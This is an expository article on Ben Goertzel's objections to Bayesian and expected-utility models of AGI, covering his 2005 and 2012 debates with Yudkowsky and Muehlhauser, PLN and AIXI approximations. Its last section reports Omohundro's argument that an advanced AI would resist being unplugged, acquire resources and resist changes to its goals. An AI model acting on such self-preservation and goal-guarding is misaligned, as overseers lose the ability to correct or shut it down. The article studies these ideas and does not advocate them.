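# Ben Goertzel's objection to Bayesian and expected-utility models as guides to building general AI

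## The ideal reasoner and the dispute before 2012

Ben Goertzel designs artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that could learn and reason across the whole range of subjects that people can, and leads OpenCog, an open-source project to build it. He objects to a model of intelligence that much of the writing on AI risk starts from. In that model, a mind holds its beliefs as probabilities, revises them by Bayes' rule, and picks the action with the best average result. Goertzel accepts the mathematics but thinks it describes machines that nobody can build, because it assumes unlimited computing power. He also doubts that a very intelligent machine would keep maximizing one fixed goal.

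He set out both objections between January and May 2012 in a written debate with Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety. The debate begins in Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. Goertzel already had ties to the institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A phys.org interview, *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (2011), lists him among the institute's advisers, and the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020) introduces him as a former director of research there. He had also been arguing about probability with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the institute, since at least 2005.

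### The ideal agent

The ideal agent is a reasoner with unlimited computing power that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Every real machine is a resource-bounded system, meaning its time, memory and computing power are limited.

Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

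Somebody picks at random between a normal coin and one with heads on both sides, tosses it and reports a head. Each coin had a 1/2 probability of being picked. The two-headed coin always lands heads and the normal one does so half the time, so the probability of a head was 3/4. The probability that the tossed coin has two heads is therefore (1 × 1/2) / (3/4), or 2/3.

The expected utility of an action a is the value U of each possible outcome o, weighted by its probability and added up:

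EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Suppose a ticket costs 0.60 and pays 1 if it rains, and the agent gives rain a probability of 0.7. Buying the ticket gains 0.40 with probability 0.7 and loses 0.60 with probability 0.3, for an expected gain of 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10. An ideal agent with no better option buys it. Hay (2005), in *Optimal agents*, defined success for AI in these terms, with a utility function that represents what people want and an optimal agent that has the highest expected utility. A Cambridge thesis, *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, treats the two formulas together as the foundations of "classical agency" before turning to agents with limited resources.

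### Why beliefs should be probabilities

The rules of probability grew up around dice and long-run frequencies, and it is not obvious that degrees of belief should follow them. Richard Cox argued in 1946 that they must. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, wrote a guide to exactly what the argument needs. It starts from demands on any system that judges how plausible a statement is, given some body of information:

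- The plausibility of a statement is a single real number, and known truths get the highest one.
- Logically equivalent statements get the same number, and learning B and then C has the same effect as learning "B and C".
- The plausibility of not-A depends only on the plausibility of A, and never rises when A's does.
- The system can cope with three unrelated statements of practically any plausibilities.

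Cox's proof also requires that the plausibility of "A and B" depend only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B. Cox's theorem is that the numbers in any system meeting such conditions can be rescaled to follow the rules of probability. After rescaling, the probability of not-A is one minus the probability of A, and the probability of "A and B" is P(B) × P(A | B). Bayes' rule follows from the second rule in one line of algebra.

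The requirement that equivalent statements get the same number takes a lot of computation to meet. Van Horn notes that a machine can always decide whether two statements of this simple logic are equivalent. However, the direct method uses a truth table, which doubles in length with every additional basic statement. A machine that has not yet established that two long formulas are equivalent may well give them different numbers, which violates Cox's conditions.

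Critics have mostly objected to a different demand, that a single number represent each belief. The statistician Glenn Shafer, whom Van Horn quotes, gave the example of life around the star Sirius. Someone who knows nothing might split belief evenly between "life" and "no life", which gives life a probability of 1/2. The same person might instead split it evenly among "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets", which gives life 1/3. Shafer took this as a reason to use two numbers, one for belief and one for doubt. Van Horn answers that the two lists express different knowledge, since whoever writes the second already knows that life needs planets. This removes the inconsistency, but he grants that Bayesians still have no agreed way to turn ignorance into numbers. He also objects, on practical grounds, that two-number theories lack the simple rule of maximizing expected utility. This dispute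 bears directly on Goertzel, whose own systems have used more than one number per belief.

The other standard argument, from Bruno de Finetti, is based on betting. It assumes that an agent's degree of belief in A is the price at which it will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if A is true, and that it will trade any number of such tickets at its prices. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together guarantee it a loss. Somebody can make a Dutch book against the agent if and only if its prices break the rules of probability.

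### From Solomonoff induction to the size of the table

Both arguments constrain how beliefs fit together but leave open where they start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains that the axioms fix only the extremes of 0 and 1 in advance. Solomonoff induction fills this gap. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and combines their predictions, giving shorter programs more weight. No machine can carry it out, because some programs run forever without producing anything and no general procedure can identify them all.

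Marcus Hutter's AIXI turns this predictor into an agent, which Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2018) describe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture*. At each moment the agent acts and receives an observation and a reward. It keeps every program that fits the whole history of actions, observations and rewards, giving simpler programs more weight. It uses these weighted programs to calculate how probable each next observation and reward would be after each possible action. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of its life. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu stress that AIXI is a formal model and far from a blueprint, because computing the best action is in general impossible, not merely slow.

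Even a far more modest ideal is out of reach. A complete set of probabilities over n yes-or-no facts must include one for each of the 2^n ways the facts can combine. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others, which leaves 2^n − 1 numbers to specify. Three facts require 7 numbers and ten require 1,023. Describing a kitchen would take more than thirty facts, and thirty already require 1,073,741,823 numbers.

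The machine also cannot store a few probabilities and calculate the others from them. *Probable Probabilities* describes the belief that this is possible as common among beginners, but if A and B each have probability 0.5, the probability of "A and B" can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Designers get around the problem by assuming that most facts do not affect each other directly. If each of the thirty facts depends directly on at most three others, a Bayesian network (a diagram of such dependencies with a small table at each fact) needs at most 240 numbers. Somebody still has to find the right dependencies, and calculating exact answers from a large, tangled network can take a very long time.

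The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011) concedes that Bayesian techniques were too inefficient to be a practical approach to AGI on the computers of the day, and that approximations were necessary. Its list of candidates includes indefinite probabilities and probabilistic logic networks, both of which are Goertzel's. The two camps disagreed about how much weight to give an ideal that both accepted no machine could compute.

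### September 2005: a quarrel about ravens

The disagreement was already public on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI and similarly drastic technologies. It began with a puzzle by the philosopher Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A white shoe is a non-black thing that is not a raven, so it should be evidence that all ravens are black, which seems absurd. The usual Bayesian reply is that, on ordinary assumptions about how one came across the shoe, it is evidence, but far too weak to notice.

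Goertzel had thought that PTL, the probabilistic inference system in his AI design Novamente, gave a different answer, and had concluded that probability theory was at fault. By 13 September he had withdrawn this and written that the two approaches basically agreed about ravens. His second, more lasting objection was that probability theory leaves out much of what a mind has to do with limited computing power. The mind has to decide which thoughts deserve processing time and which earlier steps deserve credit for a later success. It also has to create new concepts and learn which lines of inference to follow. Goertzel granted that a mind could do all of this consistently with probability theory, but argued that the theory does not suggest the mechanisms for doing it.

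Yudkowsky (2005), in *Re: Hempel's Paradox*, replied that Goertzel was treating probability theory as a library of routines for solving problems. He argued that designers may use whatever fast algorithm they like, and that probability theory is how they find out when it has gone wrong: "It's your sanity check." He compared it to casting out nines, which catches mistakes in multiplication by adding up digits. As an example, he described a complicated formula that a colleague, Michael Wilson, had sent him. Yudkowsky saw at once that it must contain an error, because by the rules of probability nobody could have computed that result from those premises. Wilson turned out to have divided by zero.

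Yudkowsky's reply answers the claim that probability theory is wrong, but it concedes a good deal to the remaining objection. A test that catches incoherent results afterwards does not help a designer who needs a way to create concepts, and Yudkowsky did not say where that mechanism would come from.

He used bets to explain what an agent loses by departing from the ideal. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if A is true and another pays 1 if A is false. An agent willing to pay 0.60 for each breaks the rules of probability, because its prices add up to 1.20 instead of 1. If it buys both tickets, it pays 1.20 and gets back 1, so it loses 0.20 whether or not A is true.

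PTL used two numbers, so Yudkowsky also considered an agent that brackets each probability. For example, the agent might buy either ticket only below 0.40 and sell only above 0.60. Nobody can make a Dutch book against this agent. If it buys both tickets, it pays less than 0.80 for a certain payout of 1, and if it sells both, it receives more than 1.20 and must pay out only 1. But if it is offered both tickets at 0.45 each, it refuses because 0.45 is above its buying price, and it misses a certain profit of 0.10. At any price p between 0.40 and 0.50, it misses a profit of 1 − 2p, which is almost 0.20 near the lower end. With a bracket from 0.48 to 0.52, the missed profit is always less than 0.04. It disappears only when the bracket shrinks to a single price, the Bayesian one. Yudkowsky called this missed profit the price of saving on computing power.

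The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the value of computing time. If working out the exact price takes computing time worth more than 0.10, the agent does well to refuse both tickets. The missed profit is also easier to spot in this example than it usually is, because A and not-A obviously belong together, and a bettor who looked at both offers at once would take them. With thousands of logically interrelated statements, finding the combination that guarantees a profit takes a lot of computation, both for the agent and for anyone trying to exploit it.

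The debate about ravens continued for a few more days. Goertzel posted an essay with a case in which he believed elementary probability theory produced no paradox. Herreshoff (2005), in *Re: Hempel's paradox redux*, quoted his description: in a population with at least one raven, drawing a random non-black thing and finding that it is not a raven would leave the estimated share of black ravens unchanged. Goertzel acknowledged a flaw in a message that Yudkowsky (2005) quoted on 15 September in a reply under the same title. He explained that his wife had compared part of the set-up to the two coins described above, where a head makes the two-headed coin twice as likely as the normal one. Later that day he recommended a paper by the philosopher Branden Fitelson as the kind of probabilistic argument that always convinced him. In a further reply, Yudkowsky (2005) said that Fitelson was largely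 making the point Yudkowsky had made at the start, that the result depends on one's assumptions about sampling and prior probabilities, and told Goertzel that he needed more practice with Bayesian problems.

Yudkowsky clearly won the argument about ravens, and the way he won it supports his claim that probability theory is good at exposing mistakes. The argument hardly involved attention, concepts or the control of inference.

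### What if resources are limited?

Goertzel later stated the objection more carefully. In *what is probability?*, a post to another mailing list on 1 January, Goertzel (2007) accepted that a completely rational individual's beliefs would fully obey the laws of probability, and that a partly rational individual's would partly obey them. But he argued that no mind with tight resource limits could fully meet the consistency assumption in Cox's theorem, which requires different routes to the same conclusion to yield the same plausibility. He reserved perfect probabilism for minds with unrealistically large resources, such as AIXItl, a version of AIXI with finite but enormous computing needs.

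He also explained that Novamente used "indefinite probabilities" in place of single numbers. Each consists of an interval from L to U and a probability b that the system's estimate will lie in that interval after N more observations. With an interval from 0.4 to 0.6, N = 100 and b = 0.9, the system is 90% confident that its estimate will be between 0.4 and 0.6 after a hundred more observations. The interval describes how far the estimate may move. Unlike the bracket in Yudkowsky's betting example, it does not by itself determine the price at which the system should buy or sell.

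Sometime after 2006, Goertzel turned the objection into a research question on the AGI mailing list. Cox and de Finetti had shown why probability theory is the best way to reason with unlimited computing resources. Goertzel asked whether anyone could extend their results to limited resources, for instance by showing that among all systems with the same resources, the most intelligent is the one whose reasoning comes closest to probability theory.

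Some members of the list doubted that such a theorem would matter. Loosemore asked his colleagues to suppose that human concepts interact through messy numbers that nobody can interpret as probabilities, and that no cleaner design can reach full intelligence. He wrote that when someone is asked whether all ravens are black, the answer depends on more than stored data about ravens. If a psychologist is asking, the person may think of mutants or of a raven painted white. Pei Wang, the designer of a reasoning system called NARS, agreed that no tractable probabilistic formalism would capture such a mechanism, but still thought that an AGI needed some numerical measure of uncertainty. Goertzel thought Loosemore's possibility unlikely and preferred to use probability for explicit factual knowledge and other methods elsewhere.

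Yudkowsky's answer to Goertzel's question conceded more than anything he had written in 2005. He denied that a mind that computes probabilities is automatically the best use of limited computing power. A programmer who knows that the task is Sudoku should write a Sudoku solver, and one who knows the exact puzzle and its solution should write a program that prints the solution. In his view, building a general probabilistic mind makes sense only when the programmer understands part of the environment, is very uncertain about the rest, and believes that the rest has a structure worth discovering. He considered these circumstances rare and took them to define AGI work. The programmer needs some prior understanding because nobody can give a program the goal of feeding starving children without some way to identify the children.

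This was an intuition that Yudkowsky said he could not yet state precisely. The easy part was that if a programmer thinks an event is 90% probable, and the program uses probabilities at all, the program should also assign it 90%. The hard part was justifying a program that assigns probabilities to things its author has never thought of. He had tried in 2006, but put the problem aside after finding that the justification depended on parts of a mind he did not know how to specify.

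He suggested that others start smaller, by calculating the expected utility of using standard "uninformative" starting probabilities on plausible problems, and then move on to programs that must discover the hidden structure of a Bayesian network. He thought such a calculation might just be possible for Levin search, a computable method of searching through programs, and he would be very impressed by anyone who managed it. He thought it could not be done even in principle for Solomonoff induction, because that method is uncomputable.

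## January 2012: does probability theory guide a machine with limited computing power?

The dialogue between Muehlhauser and Goertzel opened on 13 January 2012 with a list of things they agreed on, including that AGI would probably arrive within the century. Muehlhauser suspected they disagreed about a more basic question, how to reason. He called his own method Technical Rationality. It combined the laws of logic, probability theory and decision theory with psychologists' findings about how people break those laws. He asked whether Goertzel had any reason to reject them.

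Goertzel replied the same day that he was a huge fan of logic and science. But he doubted Technical Rationality because it had no practical track record, unlike the looser reasoning that had produced science and technology, and because its mathematical justification did not cover real machines. He repeated his 2007 point that only a mind with arbitrarily much computing power could meet the consistency condition in Cox's theorem. He thought de Finetti's betting argument and similar arguments had the same defect, and called them "irrelevant to reality" except as inspiration for people of a certain temperament.

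### Two routes to 10,403

Suppose a program has to estimate the probability that 10,403 is prime and has no time to look for factors. It can get a quick estimate from the prime number theorem. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln 10,403 is about 9.25, roughly 10.8% of numbers of this size are prime. All of those primes are odd, so the share among odd numbers is twice as high, about 22%. Division would show that 10,403 is 101 × 103. The ideal agent assigns a probability of 0 to 10,403 being prime, even before seeing any evidence, because the factorization follows from arithmetic alone.

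The program's estimate of the probability that 10,403 is prime moves away from the correct value, 0, before reaching it. Neither 3, 5 nor 7 divides 10,403, and each failure raises the estimate, which should reach about 47%. After trying every prime below 100, the program should be about 96% confident that the number is prime, because the range from 10,000 to 11,000 contains 106 primes and only four composites with no prime factor below 100. Then it tries 101, and the estimate drops to 0. The extra work still improves the estimate on average, since it correctly sorts most numbers of this size. But approximating the ideal cannot mean that every step moves every belief closer to the ideal one.

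*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, gives a similar example in which somebody offers you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simpler facts you are sure of, so an ideal agent collects the money, but few real people could. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) calls this difficulty by its usual name, the problem of logical omniscience.

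Goertzel, if anything, understated the mathematical problem. *Inductive Coherence* (2016), a paper about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, points out that no computable assignment can be fully coherent. A fully coherent assignment would represent what a reasoner could know after thinking forever, so for a theory as rich as arithmetic, no finite amount of computing power is enough to produce one.

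### "Approximated by finite beings"

Muehlhauser answered on 14 January that nobody has infinite computing power, and that the point of Bayesian probability theory is to provide an ideal that "can be approximated by finite beings". He argued that science, for example, had succeeded because it approximated this ideal much better than faith or tradition did, and that it could do better still by trying harder to approximate it. He said that if he were asked to program an AI with the most accurate possible model of reality, he would use computable approximations of Solomonoff induction and Bayesian decision theory.

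Muehlhauser also denied that Technical Rationality always calls for explicit calculation. Goertzel had once consulted on a project about cognitive biases in data analysts, and he wondered whether reducing those biases would help as much as changing the workplace culture. Muehlhauser replied that if teaching the analysts about biases lowered the project's expected value, Technical Rationality would recommend against teaching them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the more general point that the principle of maximizing expected utility picks out acts and does not prescribe the thinking that leads to them, so habits and rules of thumb may be efficient ways to satisfy it. A Bayesian therefore doesn't have to calculate constantly. But this also makes the ideal less useful to a designer, who learns only that the machine should use whatever method works best.

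On 21 January Goertzel granted that Bayes' rule is always true in the formal sense, just as 1 + 1 = 2 is. He objected that no theorem identifies the best way to reason about uncertain knowledge with extremely limited computing resources. Muehlhauser seemed to assume that the best way was to use the rules of probability explicitly, which Goertzel called an "act of faith". Goertzel also dismissed the Bayesian account of science as naive, though he referred readers to one of his essays instead of arguing the case. The example of science does not settle much either way, because neither man had a measure of how closely science or tradition approximates Bayesian reasoning, and science differs from tradition in many other ways that might explain its success.

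In his last reply of the month, also on 21 January, Muehlhauser was no longer sure how much they disagreed. He wrote that he had already agreed that no machine would use Solomonoff induction and Bayesian probability theory in practice, because they are not computable. His point had been "their provable optimality given infinite computation", with qualifications for which he cited AIXI.

This was a retreat from Muehlhauser's proposal, a week earlier, to build an AI on approximations of the ideal. The ideal's optimality supports that proposal only if something connects the ideal to its approximations. Goertzel had asked for this connection, and Muehlhauser did not supply it.

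### What OpenCog took from the theory

Goertzel's own design shows that his objection was narrower than "irrelevant" suggests. On 21 January he described OpenCog as a system in which one component automatically learned small programs, with a deliberate bias towards short ones that he had taken from Solomonoff's theory. Another component reasoned using Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which he supposed should count as Bayesian. Other AI methods worked alongside them. The design was "maybe 50% implemented", and Goertzel expected the finished system to begin as a childlike mind that people would have to teach. He concluded that Solomonoff induction and probability theory were useful tools for building AGI but not "all-powerful".

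An earlier book by Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, *Probabilistic Logic Networks*, accepted the arguments of Cox and de Finetti as good grounds for treating probability theory as the "right" way to measure uncertainty. That is hard to reconcile with "irrelevant to reality", and Goertzel did not explain the change in January. His practice was more consistent than his statements. Among other things, the book required PLN to agree with probability theory wherever the theory gives answers for a reasonable amount of calculation, and to fall back on other heuristics elsewhere.

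The simplest PLN belief consists of two numbers, a strength and a confidence. The strength is a probability, and the confidence measures how firmly the system holds it. A strength of 0.6 with confidence 1 is a probability of 0.6 known for certain, while 0.6 with confidence 0.2 is little more than a guess. Rules then combine beliefs. One of the deduction rules estimates what share of A's are C's from what the system knows about a third group, B:

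s(AC) = s(AB) × s(BC) + (1 − s(AB)) × (s(C) − s(B) × s(BC)) / (1 − s(B))

Here s(AB) is the share of A's that are B's, and s(B) is the share of all things that are B's. Suppose 90% of a shop's tent buyers are hikers and 80% of hikers own a compass. Among all customers, 20% are hikers and 30% own a compass. The first term is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The second term, for tent buyers who are not hikers, is 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.16) / 0.80 = 0.0175. Adding the two gives an estimate that about 74% of tent buyers own a compass.

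The calculation takes a fraction of a second because the rule assumes that, once you know whether a customer hikes, knowing whether they bought a tent doesn't help predict whether they own a compass. Without that assumption, the figures hardly constrain the answer. If tent buyers make up only 2% of customers, the same figures would allow none or all of them to own a compass. PLN's formula follows correctly from probability theory if the assumption holds, but the system usually cannot check whether it does.

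The rules also don't determine which inferences to draw first. Goertzel and colleagues called this by far the hardest part of building PLN, because the number of possible chains of inference grows unacceptably fast. In principle, a system could choose each step by its probability of success. They did not find this feasible, and instead used non-probabilistic algorithms to discard unpromising chains. With this combination of probabilistic rules and non-probabilistic algorithms, PLN combined findings from different biomedical abstracts and learned to play fetch in a simulated world.

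Goertzel had made this complaint about the control of thought in 2005, and he now had experience of building a system to support it. His remedy was to have different methods help one another, which he called cognitive synergy. *Cognitive Synergy Between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel, 2011) describes how OpenCog uses it to control virtual agents and robots. Goertzel and Monroe later generalized the idea in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, claiming that any intelligence with limited resources will mix general principles such as Solomonoff induction with structures that suit its tasks and surroundings.

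### Is closer to the ideal better?

Even if a method is ideal with unlimited computing power, getting closer to it is not necessarily better when computing power is limited. Researchers who favoured the Bayesian ideal had recognized this long before 2012. Horvitz, in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (2013), a reissue of a 1987 paper, divided the value of a computation into the value of the better decision it yields and the losses from computing itself, such as delay. Suppose a full analysis of a patient leads to a treatment worth 95 but takes ten minutes, and each minute of delay reduces that value by 3. A rule of thumb immediately yields a treatment worth 85. The full analysis is then worth 95 − 30 = 65, which is 20 less than the rule of thumb. Horvitz concluded that limited resources can lead even devout Bayesians to admire heuristics.

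In some cases, more computation does bring a machine steadily closer to the Bayesian answer. In *Bounded Conditioning*, also a reissue of work from the 1980s, Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper (2013) presented a method for calculating upper and lower bounds on a probability in a Bayesian network. The method splits the problem into manageable parts and starts with those expected to matter most. The bounds only tighten, and they meet at the exact answer if the machine has time to finish. They tested the method on several networks, including a complex model of intensive-care medicine. This is the kind of approximation Muehlhauser needed, but it can be used only after somebody has built the network.

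Muehlhauser could say that Horvitz's comparison of the two treatments is itself an expected-utility calculation, so the ideal still governs the choice of method. The difficulty is that choosing a method also takes time. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, pointed out in 1995 that this second problem is often harder than the first. They proposed to stop asking which action or calculation is best and to ask which program is best for a given machine:

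l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

V is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in environment E. They called a program bounded-optimal if it maximizes V. The designer uses expected utility to compare programs, but the bounded-optimal program need not contain any probabilities.

Russell and Subramanian constructed provably bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, and illustrated them with a model of an automated mail-sorting facility. Goertzel's statement that there were no theorems was therefore too sweeping, although the mail-sorting example doesn't show how to build an AGI. They also considered designs that would reach the ideal choice if given enough time, such as a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long. They believed, but did not prove, that such designs may be poor starting points for good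 programs on real machines. This is close to Goertzel's position, although Russell and Subramanian kept expected utility as their standard.

### AIXI on a workstation

The best evidence for Muehlhauser already existed when he wrote. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, which a journal published in 2011, built a working agent directly from the definition of AIXI. They replaced each of its two uncomputable or unaffordable parts:

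- AIXI learns by weighing every computable explanation of its history. Their agent considers only trees that predict the next bit of data from the most recent ones, and gives small trees more weight. For this restricted class it does the Bayesian calculation exactly.
- AIXI plans by examining every possible future up to some number of steps ahead, and the number of futures multiplies with each step. Their agent simulates a sample of futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

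Nobody told the agent the rules of the games it played. Given enough experience and simulation, it came close to optimal play on eight small problems, including noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and several mazes. It matched or beat two rival learning algorithms on all eight. The amount of experience and computing time it needed varied widely. A four-cell maze took 5,000 steps of experience and 0.1 seconds per move, while the poker game took five million steps. In a game called Tiger, where the agent listens at two doors to work out which one hides a tiger, near-optimal play took 25,000 simulated futures and 10.6 seconds per move.

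The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings and what was in its direct line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable.

Veness and colleagues also compared their planner with a cruder one that does not converge on AIXI's plan however long it runs, giving both the same number of simulations. On seven of the eight small problems, the average reward per step differed by 0.05 or less. On the eighth, a harder version of Tiger in which the agent must listen while seated and then stand up before opening a door, their planner averaged 3.97 and the cruder one −0.97. Being closer to the ideal never hurt, and it helped a great deal where success required several steps in sequence. Veness and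 colleagues attributed the small differences elsewhere to their choice of modest problems.

They thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound, because its trees would need a prohibitive amount of experience to predict such data. They also had to give up AIXI's own method of exploring, which is to try something new whenever the expected value of the information justifies it, because this was computationally intractable over any realistic planning horizon. Instead, they made the agent act at random some of the time, and less often as it gained experience. In Pac-Man, nearly every early move was random, and about 37% still were after 100,000 steps.

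The agent's designers derived both of its main parts from AIXI's formula, so the ideal was useful to engineers. Goertzel could still be right in his estimate, on 21 January, that work of this kind had low odds of leading to powerful AGI. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) extended the method to make background knowledge easier to build in. But *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes approximations of AIXI as impractical, and notes that brute-force versions need very rapidly increasing computing power for equal gains in intelligence.

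The word "approximated" also needs qualifying. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI, as normally defined, is not even computable in the limit, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses that is sure to settle eventually on AIXI's choice. The paper also constructs a version that is computable in the limit and whose expected reward is within a chosen margin of the maximum. Muehlhauser's claim holds in that weaker form, with no bound on how long the guesses take to settle.

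### How much AIXI's optimality proves

Muehlhauser's final position relied on optimality given infinite computation, and three years later that also looked weaker. AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs, but a program's length depends on the programming language. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and AIXI's inventor, Hutter, showed that no such guarantee exists for an agent that acts.

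Their main construction starts from any computable policy, however bad. They define an environment, ν, that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments, ξ, as long as the agent follows the policy. If it ever deviates, it gets a reward of 0 forever. They then choose a language that produces the weights

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% confident that it is in ν. Following the policy never changes this confidence, because ν and ξ predict the same observations until the agent deviates. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent expects at most about 0.0099 from deviating. It will stick to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter gave the example of a policy that predicts bits correctly only one time in three. AIXI with these weights follows it indefinitely, although random guessing would be right half the time.

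Unlimited computing power does not help, because the agent is already doing the Bayesian calculation perfectly. Leike and Hutter drew two further conclusions:

- A standard measure of machine intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, depends on the language in the same way. An AIXI built with one language can score close to the minimum when the measure uses another.
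- AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. But so is every other policy, because for each there is some computable environment that rewards it and punishes its rivals.

The only remaining claim is that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when the average uses AIXI's own weights, which is close to true by definition. Leike and Hutter considered their bad languages unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural language. They thought AIXI might still serve as a gold standard, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats that description while accepting the problem. The qualifications in Muehlhauser's "subject to qualifications" were therefore substantial. The theorems show that AIXI acts perfectly on its starting assumptions, but a designer still needs some other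 reason to think those assumptions are good.

Leike and Hutter attributed the problem to too little exploration, and suggested making the agent explore more than the Bayesian calculation recommends. Veness and colleagues had already done this to save computation. A random move would also free an agent from the trap above, because a single reward after deviating proves that the agent is not in ν. The shortcut therefore does better in this case than the full Bayesian calculation. But BayesExp, the best-understood agent of this kind, must sometimes take actions that by its own estimate are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

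## March to May 2012: will an advanced AI behave like a goal maximizer?

Alongside the January argument about probability, Muehlhauser and Goertzel had disagreed about a machine that reshapes every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Under Goertzel's working definition of intelligence, "achieving complex goals in complex environments", such a machine could be highly intelligent, but he still thought its goal was stupid. Muehlhauser replied that the goal was stupid only by the standards of somebody with other goals, and that a machine with vastly superhuman abilities would probably not give it up. If Muehlhauser was right, nobody could count on greater intelligence to correct an AI that started with a bad goal.

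Goertzel answered on 10 March, again citing the limits of computing power. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation compared with many other things an intelligent system does. A real mind may therefore run partly on implicit processes, which work without deliberate reflection and interact with the outside world in complicated ways. He suggested that such a mind might naturally drift away from some goals and towards others. He had a strong intuition that it would drift away from the Mickey Mouse goal, but admitted he had no rigorous argument.

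Finding the best action can take a lot of computation. A delivery robot with twelve stops can visit them in 479,001,600 different orders, so it does better to reuse a few routes that have worked before than to compare every order each morning. An observer might then predict its movements better from its habits than from its goal of delivering quickly. But the robot still has that goal, and if somebody closes a road and it has time to plan, it will look for the fastest remaining route. The computation required for planning explains why a system would act out of habit, but not why it would abandon its goal, which Goertzel also needed to show.

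To attempt this step, Goertzel imagined a highly intelligent system that interacts freely with the universe and may change its top-level goals in response to experience. He thought such a system would be very unlikely to end up with the Mickey Mouse goal. This assumes that the system would be willing to change its top-level goals, which Muehlhauser doubted. Goertzel did not rule out stable goals. In January he had mentioned GOLEM, a design of his that might keep its initial goals while repeatedly rewriting itself, though he was unsure whether anyone could build it.

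Since 2010 Goertzel had been complaining about what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of how to make it friendly would almost certainly kill everyone. On 11 March Muehlhauser acknowledged that this view was common at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He did accept Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs would protect their goals and try to improve themselves. Omohundro's company was trying to build self-improving software.

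### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, argued that self-improvement pushes every AI towards the same design, whether it starts as a neural network, a theorem prover or something else. Earlier arguments for maximizing expected utility started from axioms that a rational agent ought to accept. Omohundro thought it hard to argue that a machine with a complicated history would obey any particular axioms, so he argued from the resources it could waste. Everything a machine does uses space, time, matter or energy, and he used "vulnerability" for anything that uses these up with no benefit by the machine's own standards.

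One of Omohundro's examples is a person who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley. These preferences are a vulnerability because the person could drive in circles indefinitely. Willingness to accept a Dutch book is another. Omohundro relied on a theorem that an agent with no such vulnerabilities must behave as if it maximizes expected utility. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove every vulnerability it finds, so it should become more like such an agent.

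The convergent instrumental goals follow from this. Omohundro's standard illustration was a chess robot that values only winning games. It can't win if somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computers would improve its play, so it has a reason to acquire them. Valuing checkers as well would lead it to play less chess, so it has a reason to resist that change. None of this requires a programmer to give the robot a wish to survive.

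In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk at the first conference in a series Goertzel founded, Omohundro (2009) listed three exceptions to the tendency of agents to protect their goals. A utility function might, oddly, reward its own alteration. An agent might adopt a taste for retaliation to deter enemies. And if a utility function takes a lot of storage, the agent might delete parts it never expects to use. This last exception is the closest Omohundro came to Goertzel's idea of drift, since it arises from limited resources, but the agent deletes only what it expects to make no difference.

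### Does the argument need competing AIs?

Goertzel read Omohundro's argument as an evolutionary one. On 11 March he wrote that it seemed to hold for a population of distinct AIs competing for resources, but failed in other cases. His example was a "mindplex", a network of minds with less individuality than human minds have. The discussion continues in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), which Muehlhauser posted on 5 May. On 11 April Muehlhauser agreed that the future was unlikely to consist of competing, fairly distinct AGIs. He said he had never thought the argument required them, but did not explain why.

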